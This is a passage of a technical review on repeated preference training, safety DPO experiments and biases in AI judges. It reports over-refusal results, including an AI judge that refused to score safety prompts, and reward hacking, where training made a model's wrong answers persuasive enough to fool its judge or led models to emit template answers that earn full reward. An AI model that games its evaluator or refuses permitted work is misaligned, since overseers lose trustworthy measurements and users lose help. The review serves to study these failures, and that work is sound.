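In one run of the 7B model, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. That run used a single random seed, but when Lin split training into ten consecutive blocks of 20 steps, the same rise and fall appeared within blocks for several seeds and both model sizes. Penalties that kept the model's parameters or outputs near their starting point didn't prevent the fall.

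Lin calls this over-optimisation, but it doesn't fit the definition used here, because the training reward itself collapsed and anyone monitoring it would have noticed. Lin attributes the collapse to the policy narrowing around brittle patterns and overwriting its general programming ability. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why training meant to raise the reward would lower it.

Replacing REINFORCE with GRPO raised the 7B model's average final score from 11.8% to 20.7%, but the gap between the best and last step of a block stayed at about 17 points. Stopping each block near its previous peak and carrying the best checkpoint forward gave 22.2% with REINFORCE. DPO trains on pairs collected before the round begins, and its scores may not fall as sharply after the peak. The precaution still takes little effort, and Yuan and colleagues used a version of it when they let Claude 2 help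 choose where to stop.

### Answers, judgements and starting points

These experiments change several things at once, so it helps to put the set-ups side by side.

| Experiment | What decides the reward or label | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, DPO | The model's grades | Latest model | Higher win rate, longer answers |
| Chen and colleagues, DPO | Implicit reward, plus pairs labelled by GPT-4 | Latest model | Higher win rate for two rounds |
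| Roe and colleagues, DPO | Newer answer always wins | Latest model | Most traits grew |
| Same study, DPO | Newer answer always wins | Original model | Hardly any growth |
| Same study, documents | Nothing, imitation only | Latest model | No growth |
| Tan and colleagues, GRPO | The model's verdicts | One continuous run | Accuracy halved |
| Lin, REINFORCE | Automatic code grader | One continuous run | Rise, then collapse |

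Training a model on its own answers doesn't seem to cause steady drift by itself. When models only imitated their predecessors, traits mostly faded, because each copy lost a little. The same was true of documents when a single model kept training on its own output without restarting. Preference pairs also train the model away from the rejected answer, and with them the traits grew.

The main evidence against self-judgement comes from Tan and colleagues, who kept the model, the problems and the algorithm the same and changed only the reward. The self-judged model ended 25.5 points below the one trained with correct answers. No experiment here isolates the effect of the reward as well for DPO. The 50% disagreement found by Zhou and colleagues suggests that many self-judged labels are unreliable, but random labels would mostly slow learning. The model would drift only if the errors pushed it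 in the same direction from round to round, as the preference for long answers does.

Roe and colleagues got clearly different results from different starting points in their DPO runs, but they changed the reference model along with the starting model, so either could be responsible. Continual training was also the riskier choice in RLHF with outside labels. When the model only imitated chat answers, the starting point made little difference. A direct test would run DPO from both starting points, with the model's own labels and with outside labels, while keeping the reference model fixed.

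### How long the gains last

The early gains showed up when judges other than the model itself assessed the outputs. They appeared with different base models and self-judging methods, and in one case in a small blind comparison by people. They also depended on outside judgements at some point. Yuan and colleagues used human rankings to select their grading examples, while the judge in DICE came from a round of DPO on GPT-4's preferences. Self-judged training seems to get more out of what a model has already learned, so the gains should eventually run out. Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three iterations and note that other self-improvement work has met the same limit.

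Yuan and colleagues report that their models kept their skills on standard benchmarks. This is roughly true, but several scores fell in both DPO rounds. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 54.5% and then 53.1% on a set of hard science questions, and from 35.5% to 33.1% and then 31.9% on a test of factual questions. A loss of a few points over two rounds would hardly matter in one product update. It might matter after ten rounds if the decline continued, but nobody has run that many.

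Lin summarises earlier work with a similar pattern. Wu and colleagues (2024) found that repeated post-training, including DPO, raised the share of problems that models solved at the first attempt, but their answers became less varied and they did worse on unfamiliar problems. Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe a more extreme case, in which prolonged training on majority votes taught models to ignore the question and give the same template answer every time. Because these answers all agree, the model earns full reward. If the template were a refusal, the model would also get a perfect refusal rate.

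## Experiments that use DPO to make models safer

Safety training with DPO can greatly reduce the success rate of attacks on a model or leave its behaviour unchanged, and much depends on where the preference pairs come from. In the one study that compared sources directly, training worked best when the model had written both answers in each pair. Only one study here ran more than two rounds. Its models became safer, but the researchers had first trained them to comply with harmful requests.

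### Pairs from one model or several

*More is Less* compares seven ways of building safety pairs. The researchers fine-tuned six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples, half of them about safety. They built each set of pairs from 10,000 safety prompts and ran one round of DPO on each set, with β = 0.1 and three passes through the data. GPT-4o then scored the models' answers to 100 harmful requests from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The last column of the table below shows the average across the six models.

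| Preferred answer from | Rejected answer from | What decided the label | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset, chosen by people | The model itself | Fixed rule | 56.5% |
| A larger model | The model itself | Fixed rule | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | The model itself | Fixed rule | 53.8% |
| Six models of similar size | The same six | Reward model | 28.3% |
| Existing dataset | Existing dataset | People | 25.7% |
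| Eleven models, including GPT-4o | The same eleven | Reward model | 22.2% |
| The model itself | The model itself | Reward model | 14.3% |

Pairs written entirely by the model gave the lowest rate for each of the six models, and a second set of harmful prompts led to the same conclusion. When the researchers built general-purpose pairs in similar ways, scores on tests of knowledge and common sense hardly differed.

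This is good evidence for on-policy answers, but their advantage is easy to overstate. Among the three sets that a reward model labelled, the model's own answers led to a rate of 14.3%, against 22.2% and 28.3% for the mixed pools. The much higher rates, around 55%, all come from sets in which a fixed rule marked the model's own answer as worse without any comparison of the two answers. The existing dataset's pairs, which other models wrote and people labelled, did about as well as the mixed pools. How the answers were labelled may therefore have mattered more than where they came from.

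The ranking also depends on how answers are judged. The study also reports a cruder attack success rate, which is based on searching answers for typical refusal phrases. On this measure, training on pairs from the pool of eleven models did better than training on self-generated pairs for five of the six models and tied for the sixth, with average attack success rates of 36% and 54% respectively. One likely reason is that models trained on their own answers refuse in their own words, which the phrase search misses. GPT-4o's judgements are probably more accurate here, but a developer who relied on the phrase search would have chosen different training data.

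The results don't include the models' attack success rates before DPO, so a rate of 55% afterwards could mean that training made a model less safe, or that it helped too little. The study didn't measure over-refusal either.

### Why a stronger model's answers did worse

The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's answers were the preferred ones, but it fell slowly and stayed fairly high with self-generated pairs. The researchers also trained a linear classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, but the preferred and rejected answers overlapped when the model had written both.

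*More is Less* proposes that easily separated pairs let a model learn style instead of safety. In the lock-picking example, GPT-4o might write a polished refusal and the smaller model a clumsy list of tools. The policy can lower its loss by writing more like GPT-4o, without becoming much more likely to refuse. Such pairs also contribute little to later training because their gradients soon shrink. Across all models and datasets, attack success was lowest at a moderate level of separability. The paper suggests that the signal from pairs that are very hard to separate may be too weak or inconsistent.

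The researchers tried to find the stylistic cue and couldn't. They started with the set that paired human-chosen answers with the model's own, which gave one model an attack success rate of 51%. The rate was 49% when they matched the lengths of the answers, 60% when they removed formatting oddities, and 53% when they kept only equally relevant answers. With 100 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so none of these changes was a clear improvement.

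The fixed labels are another possible explanation. These models had already had some safety training, so some of their own answers were presumably refusals, and the rule marked those as worse too. If GPT-4o also refused, the two answers differed only in style. If GPT-4o gave a cautious answer to a borderline question, the pair trained the model to refuse less. One way to separate the two explanations is to keep GPT-4o's answers but let a reward model choose between them and the models' own. The pool of eleven models comes close to that test, and its much lower attack success rate suggests that the labels were a large part of the problem.

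### Near-perfect training scores and no refusals

DPO can fail even with on-policy pairs. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to train a Brazilian Portuguese model with DPO to refuse harmful requests. The model has 1.72 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

The first attempt used pairs that the model had not written, and the report says only that it over-optimised without improving. The third used about 28,400 pairs from other developers, together with a second public dataset, and also failed to make the model safer. The second attempt is the most informative because the model had generated the pairs itself, with a good refusal preferred to an observed harmful answer. It consisted of two training runs at β = 0.1:

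| Run | Steps | Average margin | Pair accuracy | Refusals on new harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 24 | 0.006 | 56% | No effect reported |
| Higher learning rate | 153 | 1.03 | About 100% | 0 of 16 |

The first run barely moved the model. In the second, the model learned to rank nearly every training pair correctly and still didn't refuse any of the 16 new requests. With so few prompts, a true refusal rate of up to about 19% would be compatible with that result. But a developer who looked only at the training metrics would have expected far more. (Pair accuracy was also a poor guide to summary quality in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues.)

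The reported rewards show how this can happen. The preferred refusals gained an average implicit reward of 0.85. At β = 0.1, this means their log-probability rose by 8.5, making them about 5,000 times more likely. The log-probability of the harmful answers fell by about 1.8, making them six times less likely. But if a refusal starts at a log-probability of −40, as in the first example of this reference, it ends at −31.5, and the model will still almost never write it.

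Menezes and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between comparing two complete answers and writing one. When the model writes, it chooses a first word and continues from there. A gain of 8.5 spread evenly over a refusal of 50 tokens is only 0.17 per token, which raises each token's probability by about 19%. If the model is far more likely to open with compliance, that increase isn't enough to change the opening.

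Supervised fine-tuning on a mix of refusals, helpful answers and general data worked after DPO had not. The final model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests, compared with about 1–3% before this stage. This result favours supervised fine-tuning over DPO for a model that rarely refuses, but it doesn't show that DPO would fail on a model that already refuses sometimes.

### A judge that would not give a score

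In the same project, Menezes and colleagues found a fault in their evaluation. They used Claude to judge answers on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality. On two of the six safety prompts, Claude refused to give a score regardless of what the tested model had answered.

The judge's API returned the refusal as a normal response with a stop reason, not as an error, so the scoring program left out the two prompts and averaged the remaining four. The published report did not show that the sample had shrunk by a third. After noticing this during the main comparison, the researchers searched all eight earlier judging reports for the same stop reason and found it in every one. They then changed the reports to show the number of scored answers and the judge's refusals.

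The fault had little effect on the project's conclusions, because the judge refused to score answers to the same two prompts for every model, and the test with 218 requests used a search for refusal phrases instead. Six answers failed that search. The researchers read them and found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and one was a real failure. The fault could do more damage in other evaluations, because a judge that declined to score only the most harmful answers would remove the failures that matter most and make the model look safer.

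A labeller could cause a similar gap during repeated DPO by refusing to compare answers to certain prompts. Those prompts would then produce no preference pairs, and every round would leave the same weakness uncorrected. *QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by using a judge without safety training, because safety-trained models often refused to assess harmful material.

### Whether the safety score comes from over-refusal

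During supervised fine-tuning, Menezes and colleagues saw models get perfect safety scores while also refusing harmless requests. One early version refused all 16 harmful test requests and half of the 34 harmless ones. The researchers then tried making general data 10%, 20% and 30% of the training mix. The model refused every harmful request at all three shares, so the safety scores were identical, but over-refusal was 32.4% with 10% general data and works out at about 15% with 30%.

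Dineen and colleagues used DPO as a baseline for their own method and compared the model before and after DPO training. They started from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, which other developers had trained to answer harmful requests. For 1,600 harmful prompts, they marked the ordinary, safety-trained Llama's answer as preferred and the uncensored model's answer as rejected. The training data contained no harmless prompts. They did one run of 100 training steps and another of 800.

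| Model | AdvBench | StrongREJECT | Direct requests in HarmBench | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 91.2% | 78.3% | 80.3% | 5.0% |
| DPO, 100 steps | 82.2% | 48.9% | 70.3% | 4.8% |
| DPO, 800 steps | 56.2% | 25.8% | 49.7% | 6.5% |
| Ordinary Llama | – | – | – | 14.9% |

The middle columns give attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests, measured with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. The last column gives the average false refusal rate on two sets of 100 harmless prompts each, one drawn from OR-Bench. Longer training greatly reduced the attack success rates. It raised false refusals by only 1.5 percentage points, or three prompts out of 200, which could easily be chance. Increased refusal of harmless requests therefore doesn't explain most of the improvement.

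The choice of training settings weakens this conclusion a little. According to the paper, training with smaller batches may make the DPO model safer but also less helpful on innocent prompts, so the table shows a run chosen partly to avoid over-refusal. The model also remained far from safe. On HarmBench prompts disguised by AutoDAN, an automated method, the attack success rate was 92.7% before DPO, 93.0% after 100 steps and 80.3% after 800.

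These pairs resemble the ones that did badly in *More is Less*, with a safer model's answer always preferred to the model's own, but here they clearly helped. An uncensored model's answers to harmful prompts are nearly always harmful, so this rule usually gave the right label. That fits the idea that mistaken labels caused much of the trouble in the other study. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two studies used different judges and an AdvBench rate of 56.2% is hardly better than the worst results in *More is Less*.

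Dineen and colleagues propose a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model against a list of 167 questions about harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness. After 100 steps, the model's attack success rate averaged 18.7% over six benchmarks, about the same as the longer DPO run (18.4%), and its false-refusal rate was only 0.67%. On HarmBench, its attack success rate was higher, at 51.8% against 43.0% for the longer DPO run. The reward counted helpfulness separately, which may explain the low false-refusal rate, but the model also criticised and revised each answer, so the two methods differ in more than their rewards.

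### The first words of an answer

Refusals often begin with the same few words. *More is Less* cites *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) for the observation that phrases such as "I cannot" can themselves become markers of a preferred answer. A model might then learn to produce these phrases without learning much about which requests are harmful.

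DPO allows this because it scores a whole answer by the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Suppose the preferred answer opens with a refusal and the rejected one with compliance. If training raises the probability of the refusal's first token from 0.001 to 0.99 and lowers that of the compliant answer's first token from 0.99 to 0.001, the gap between the two log ratios grows by 13.8. At β = 0.1, the first token alone then contributes 1.38 to the margin. The loss would fall to 0.22 even if the probabilities of all later tokens in both answers stayed the same.

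Such a model would pass a test that lets it write from the beginning, but if a harmful answer got started, the model would continue it much as before. The Manacá run may have failed in the opposite way, with a margin that came mostly from later words and left the opening unchanged. The average margin looks the same in both cases, but a developer could tell them apart by computing the log ratios token by token. None of the experiments here report those ratios.

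### Safety training, then helpfulness training

Developers rarely train for safety alone. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested whether a later round of DPO for helpfulness undoes an earlier one for safety. The tests used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model uses simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky to carry out carelessly. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes medicine without specifying the dose. A safe model checks or asks instead of guessing.

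Plaut used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from attempts at the tasks by 27 models. Two AI judges scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. Each model trained on half of the tasks and was tested on the other half, using the judge that had not labelled its training pairs. The second stage used the model from the first stage as its reference. The table averages the published results over the four models and both judges.

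| Training | Safety, β = 0.1 | Helpfulness, β = 0.1 | Safety, β = 0.05 | Helpfulness, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.46 | 2.21 | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.18 | 1.69 | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.05 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.12 | 1.70 | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 1.97 | 1.71 | 2.13 | 1.67 |

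About 84% of the safety gain survived helpfulness training at either value of β. When helpfulness training came first, almost none of the difference in helpfulness survived safety training. Earlier studies of chat models had found safety to be fragile, and Plaut had expected the same. Plaut argues that the KL penalty can't explain the result, because the first stage had the same kind of penalty and changed the models much more.

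The table suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the helpfulness training may have been weak. Plaut mentions this possibility but considers it unlikely. When applied to the original models, the training didn't raise helpfulness at all, and a second stage that changes little will leave most of the first stage's gains in place. The original models already scored fairly well on helpfulness, so they may not have had much room to improve. But the models had plenty of room after safety training, and helpfulness training recovered only about a fifth to a quarter of the helpfulness they had lost.

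Safety and helpfulness moved in opposite directions across the configurations ($R^2$ = 0.77), partly because a total refusal usually scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. But a model can score well on both by gathering information first, and the training data included attempts by GPT-5.1 that did this. Models trained on both goals didn't learn this strategy. Too little data may explain the failure, since training on both goals used only 2,093 or 3,580 pairs, depending on the judge, while training on either goal alone used more than 10,000.

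### Repeated training on safety and helpfulness together

Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, come closest to repeated DPO for safety. They first fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on harmful answers to remove existing safety training. They then trained each model over five to eight stages, with about 1,000 new preference pairs per stage, starting each stage from the latest model.

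Within a stage, other models rewrote harmful requests to find ones that the current model still fulfilled. The current model wrote several answers to each, and two fixed AI judges scored them for safety and helpfulness. The answer with the higher helpfulness score became the preferred one. Safety entered through an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g-0.99\,\Delta s\,]\big)$$

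Here $g$ is the gap between the two answers' log ratios and $\Delta s$ is the preferred answer's safety score minus the rejected answer's. If the more helpful answer is much less safe, $\Delta s$ is negative and training targets a smaller gap, or even a reversed one.

Saha and colleagues describe their weights, 0.99 for safety and 0.01 for helpfulness, as putting safety first. The original version of this loss divides the bracketed term inside $\sigma$ by the helpfulness weight, but they dropped the division because it made the gradients too large. This gave helpfulness much more influence than the stated weights suggest. If the labels follow Bradley-Terry with a helpfulness gap $\Delta h$, the loss is lowest when the expression inside $\sigma$ equals $\Delta h$. With the division, this gives $\beta g=0.01\,\Delta h+0.99\,\beta\,\Delta s$. Without it, the weight on $\Delta h$ is 1 instead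 of 0.01.

Safety scores on harmful requests improved by an average of 41.2% compared with the models after the reset, while helpfulness scores on the same requests fell by 9.4%. These are relative changes in automatic scores from judges that were not used in training. Some loss of helpfulness is expected on harmful requests, because fulfilling them counts as helpful. Helpfulness also fell by 4.1% on harmless requests, but this average covers two sets of prompts and leaves out a third, drawn from XSTest, a benchmark designed to provoke over-refusal. The omitted set would have been the most useful for telling whether the models had become overcautious.

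Human raters also found the trained models safer. On 30 harmful prompts per model, the average safety rating rose from 2.57 to 3.50 out of 5, and the helpfulness rating rose from 4.36 to 4.53. Only one person rated each answer. The researchers also compared their method with training on a fixed, human-labelled dataset of about 70,000 examples. They report an average advantage of 7.9% in the safety ratings for their method, but most of it came from one model, Gemma 2 2B, and the fixed dataset led to safer models in two of the four cases.

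Saha and colleagues report consistent trends over the stages, with minor fluctuations and no collapse of the kind seen in reinforcement learning. This is encouraging for repeated DPO with an outside labeller, but progress was easy because the starting model had been trained to comply and so gave many harmful answers that could be corrected. The researchers warn that results may differ for models that are already safety-tuned. New prompts aimed at the current model's failures probably also helped, because they gave each stage real mistakes to correct.

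### From one round to several

Only Saha and colleagues repeated the cycle of sampling, labelling and training for safety. Plaut ran two stages, but they had different goals, and other models had written most of the pairs beforehand. The safety experiments in *More is Less* and *QA-LIGN* used a single round, and the Manacá attempts were separate trials.

The advantage of self-generated pairs should carry over to repeated DPO if the current model writes new answers in every round. Pairs kept from early rounds gradually lose this advantage as the model changes. A single round can't show whether the reward model's errors accumulate, and the evaluations in *More is Less* would not have detected any over-refusal those errors caused.

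The longer DPO run in *QA-LIGN* is a rough substitute for further rounds, since both let the model move further from the original. Its attack success rate kept falling with little increase in false refusals, but more than half of its answers to AdvBench were still harmful at the end. In the worked example with three answers, the decline began only once most harmful answers were gone, and the 800-step run may have stopped well before that point.

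The Manacá result matters most for the first round. If a model refuses 2% of the time and writes five answers per prompt, only about 10% of prompts yield a refusal for the labeller to prefer. For the other 90%, both answers in every pair comply. The developer therefore needs refusals from another source before on-policy rounds can do much. After every round, the developer also needs to test the model on both harmful and harmless requests, using answers it writes freely.

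## AI judges related to the model they grade

If the same judge labels the training pairs and grades the trained model, a rising score can't show whether the answers improved or only came to suit that judge. A second judge helps only as far as its errors differ from the first one's. Experiments have measured large distortions of this kind after supervised fine-tuning and a small one after a single round of DPO. Much of what earlier studies counted as judges favouring their own answers may have been uncertainty, but an uncertain judge can still mislead a developer who trains against it.

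### A simple model of shared quirks

Suppose that training raises the labelling judge's score partly because the answers improve and partly because they fit the judge's quirks, such as a liking for numbered lists. Let $g$ be the real gain, $b$ the gain that comes only from the quirks, and ρ the share of those quirks that the evaluating judge also has. Then

$$\text{measured gain}=g+\rho b$$

With $g=2$ and $b=8$, three judges would report very different gains for the same model:

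| Evaluating judge | ρ | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| The labelling judge | 1 | 10 |
| A related judge | 0.5 | 6 |
| An unrelated judge | 0 | 2 |

The trained model may even be worse than the original. If $g=-2$ and $b=8$, every judge with ρ above 0.25 reports an improvement.

If neither $b$ nor ρ is negative, the second judge's reading is an upper limit on the real gain, but it doesn't determine the gain. For example, readings of 10 from the labelling judge and 6 from another judge fit a real gain of 2 (ρ = 0.5), a real gain of 6 (ρ = 0) or a loss of 6 (ρ = 0.75). If both readings are 10, either the quirks contributed nothing or the second judge shares them completely.

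The model assumes that quality and quirks add up on a common scale, that one number describes how much two judges share, and that the evaluating judge's other errors average out. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) prove a formal version in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. They split the labelling judge's error into a lasting bias and random noise, and write λ for what is called ρ here. If the evaluating judge's remaining errors average zero for every model the process could select, the expected measured gain differs from the true gain by exactly λ times the change in the bias. They also point out that λ can't be inferred from the judges' names, because models from different companies can share a bias, and two judges built on the same model may share less of it if their prompts differ.

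### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a judge grades a model trained on output from the judge or a related model. They distinguish three relationships between the judge and the model that generated the training data. The two can be the same model, one can be fine-tuned from the other or trained on its answers, or they can belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

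In the main experiment, three teacher models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of each student model, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each teacher's answers. They chose student versions with no earlier instruction training because such training might have passed on another model's style. The teachers then judged the students against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

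If a student's win rate is $w_{\text{own}}$ when its teacher judges and $w_{\text{other}}$ when the rival's teacher judges, the leakage score simplifies to

$$\frac{w_{\text{own}}-w_{\text{other}}}{w_{\text{own}}+w_{\text{other}}}$$

averaged over the two students. With Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If both judges were equally partial, each would give its own student about 62% of the wins and the other judge would give that student 38%. The table shows how the score changed with the relationship.

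| Relationship between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, similar version | 8.9% |
| Same family, older version | 2.8% |

An intermediate model therefore did little to weaken the effect. A developer who trains on data from an open model may not know that the open model learned from the judge.

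The effect nearly disappeared between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, at −0.1% for Mistral and 1.7% for Qwen. This doesn't show that the two judges are fair, because the score only measures how much they disagree, and any preferences they share cancel out. Both had large scores when compared with Gemini (between 16.4% and 27.9%). The simplest reading is that GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences and Gemini has different ones. In that case, Llama would be a poor independent check on a model trained with GPT-4o.

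The effect was also much weaker under DPO. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral on human-written data, then had each teacher choose between two responses to every prompt and trained on those choices. The leakage score was 5.2%, equivalent to a win split of roughly 53% to 47%. This result is the closest to repeated DPO and suggests that a judge passes on less of its style by choosing between answers than by writing them. But it covers only one round, and nobody has measured the score after five. A labeller with a constant bias pushes the policy in the same direction every round.

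Style seems to explain a good part of the leakage. In a later version of the experiment, another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style while keeping the content, and the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges showed leakage even though they did about as well as guessing when asked to pick out their own student's answers, so asking a judge whether it recognises an answer doesn't test for leakage. A small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82.4% of the time.

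### Measuring whether judges favour themselves

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than they deserve. A judge's win rate for itself can't measure it, because a strong model may prefer its own answers for good reason. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore subtract an outside estimate of quality. If $\delta$ is the true quality gap between the judge's answer and its rival's, and $s$ is the judge's bias towards itself, their score is

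$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta+s)-\sigma(\delta)\big]$$

In practice, the second term is the win rate according to three "gold" judges (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). This correction can change whether a judge appears to favour itself. Qwen2.5 72B gave itself 52.3% of wins against Llama 3.1 70B, which is more than the 50.0% Llama gave it but less than the 54.5% the gold judges gave it, so if anything Qwen underrated its own answers. The gold judges agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons.

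The reported bias was largest in small models. It was 41.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5 0.5B but 2.1 for the 14B version, both compared with Llama 3.1 70B. The first figure may reflect random judging. A judge that picks winners at random picks itself half the time, so if the gold judges gave a very weak model 8% of the wins, random choice alone would produce a bias of 42 points.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models favour their own answers, comparing only answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 models to 100 prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each model then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, with each pair shown in both orders. The bias is the share of pairs in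 which the model chose its own answer in both orders, minus the rate at which it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own.

The results ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. Stronger models weren't reliably fairer. A neutral result also doesn't necessarily show that a model judges fairly, because Llama 3.2 3B scored almost exactly zero but its choice depended on presentation order in nearly every comparison.

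The method has two limitations. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average for the same answer, so pairs scored within 0.25 points of each other may well differ in quality. The baseline also fails to remove a judge's general preference for a style, which Yang and colleagues meant it to do. It counts every pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge was consistent, regardless of which answers the judge preferred. If a judge likes long answers and also writes them, the method records its preference for length as self-preference.

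### Bias or uncertainty

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that many measurements of self-preference don't separate bias from uncertainty. Researchers usually count self-preference when a judge picks its own answer over a better one. But these are mostly questions the judge got wrong, so it may not be able to tell which answer is better, and its vote may be close to random whoever wrote the answers.

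Their control keeps the question and the better answer but replaces the judge's own answer with another model's answer that is also worse. The judge has no answer of its own in this comparison. For a judge $J$, a better reference answer $o_R$, its own answer $o_J$ and the substitute $o_K$, the self-preference on one question is

$$\Delta=P_J(o_J\text{ beats }o_R)-P_J(o_K\text{ beats }o_R)$$

They applied this to four earlier experimental designs, including the one in *Beyond the Surface*, for a total of 37,448 comparisons. On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the tests remained statistically significant. The abstract seems to link the other 89.6% to the significant tests, but the body of the paper attributes it to uncertainty. The table shows some of the results.

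| Judge and task | Vote for own worse answer | Excess over control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general instructions | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B, general instructions | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, knowledge questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

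The smallest Qwen model was indeed choosing at random. With the control, the order of the three Qwen models on general instructions reverses, and the largest has the most self-preference instead of the least. So the advice to use a larger judge to reduce self-preference doesn't hold here, although a larger judge still makes fewer errors overall.

The average of 10.4% combines widely varying results. It matches an unweighted mean of the relative reductions in 50 tests. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge preferred the substitute to its own answer, and these offset tests in which a third or more of the bias remained. The control may also remove too much, because a judge could prefer a sibling model's substitute for the same stylistic reasons that it prefers its own answer. The calculation would then treat the similarity between related models as uncertainty. Roytburg and colleagues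 report similar results with other ways of choosing substitutes, but the ones they describe match substitutes on answers or ability, not style.

The objection is a convincing correction to claims that judges recognise and favour their own output, but it is less reassuring for preference training. If an uncertain judge relies on a confident tone or a tidy layout, its errors will consistently favour responses with those features, and training will make the features more common, whichever model wrote the responses.

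### What happens over repeated rounds

The simple model's total gains, 2 points of real improvement and 8 points of quirk, could build up over four rounds. In this invented example, the real gains per round are 2, 1, 0 and −1, and each round adds 2 points of quirk.

| Round | Real gain so far | Labelling judge reports | Judge with ρ = 0.5 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
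| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 6 |

The labelling judge's scores rise in every round, including the fourth, which made the model worse. The half-related judge's scores (ρ = 0.5) stay level in the fourth round, so the decline looks like a harmless plateau. Only a judge with ρ below 0.5 would give falling scores.

New test prompts don't solve this problem, because the quirk is in the judge, and a policy that has learned to exploit it will do so on those prompts too.

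In a direct example, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with DPO against an AI judge that didn't see the correct answers. On the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share of correct answers went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In the terms of the simple model, the gain measured by the judge was 22 points and the real gain was slightly negative. Over five rounds, the judge's pass rate stayed near 90%, and accuracy on a smaller sample didn't change measurably.

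The model made about as many mistakes as before, but they had become more persuasive. The original, unchanged judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 89% after one round. For an 8B version, the figure rose from 44% to 93%. When an exact check of the answer replaced the judge in training, with the same algorithm and data, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between the judge's scores and true accuracy barely moved, so the judge caused the inflation. The size of the effect may not be typical, because 20% accuracy is low for a 4B model on these problems and the judge was already far too lenient before training.

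Given these error rates, developers also can't rely on a judge they have validated only once. Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend checking the judge against a trusted reference on answers produced after training. In repeated DPO, developers would need to do this in each round.

A held-out judge, one not used for labelling, can lower ρ, but it must also not be used to choose the final model. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that if 100 models are equally good and a developer keeps the one with the highest noisy score, the expected gain is about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise, all of it spurious. A judge used to decide when each round stops is also part of the training process.

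Human raters can notice problems that no AI judge penalises, but using them doesn't guarantee ρ = 0, since people may also prefer longer or more confident answers. Human raters help most when they can check a claim instead of forming an impression. On safety questions, for example, an expert could check whether the instructions in an answer would work.

Verifiable outcomes come closest to ρ = 0 because a calculation is right or wrong whatever its style. A safety test can sometimes use them, for instance to check whether an agent in a simulation deleted a file it had been told to keep. Such a check covers only the property it tests, and no program can verify whether refusing an ambiguous request about locks was right.

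### Judges that share mistakes

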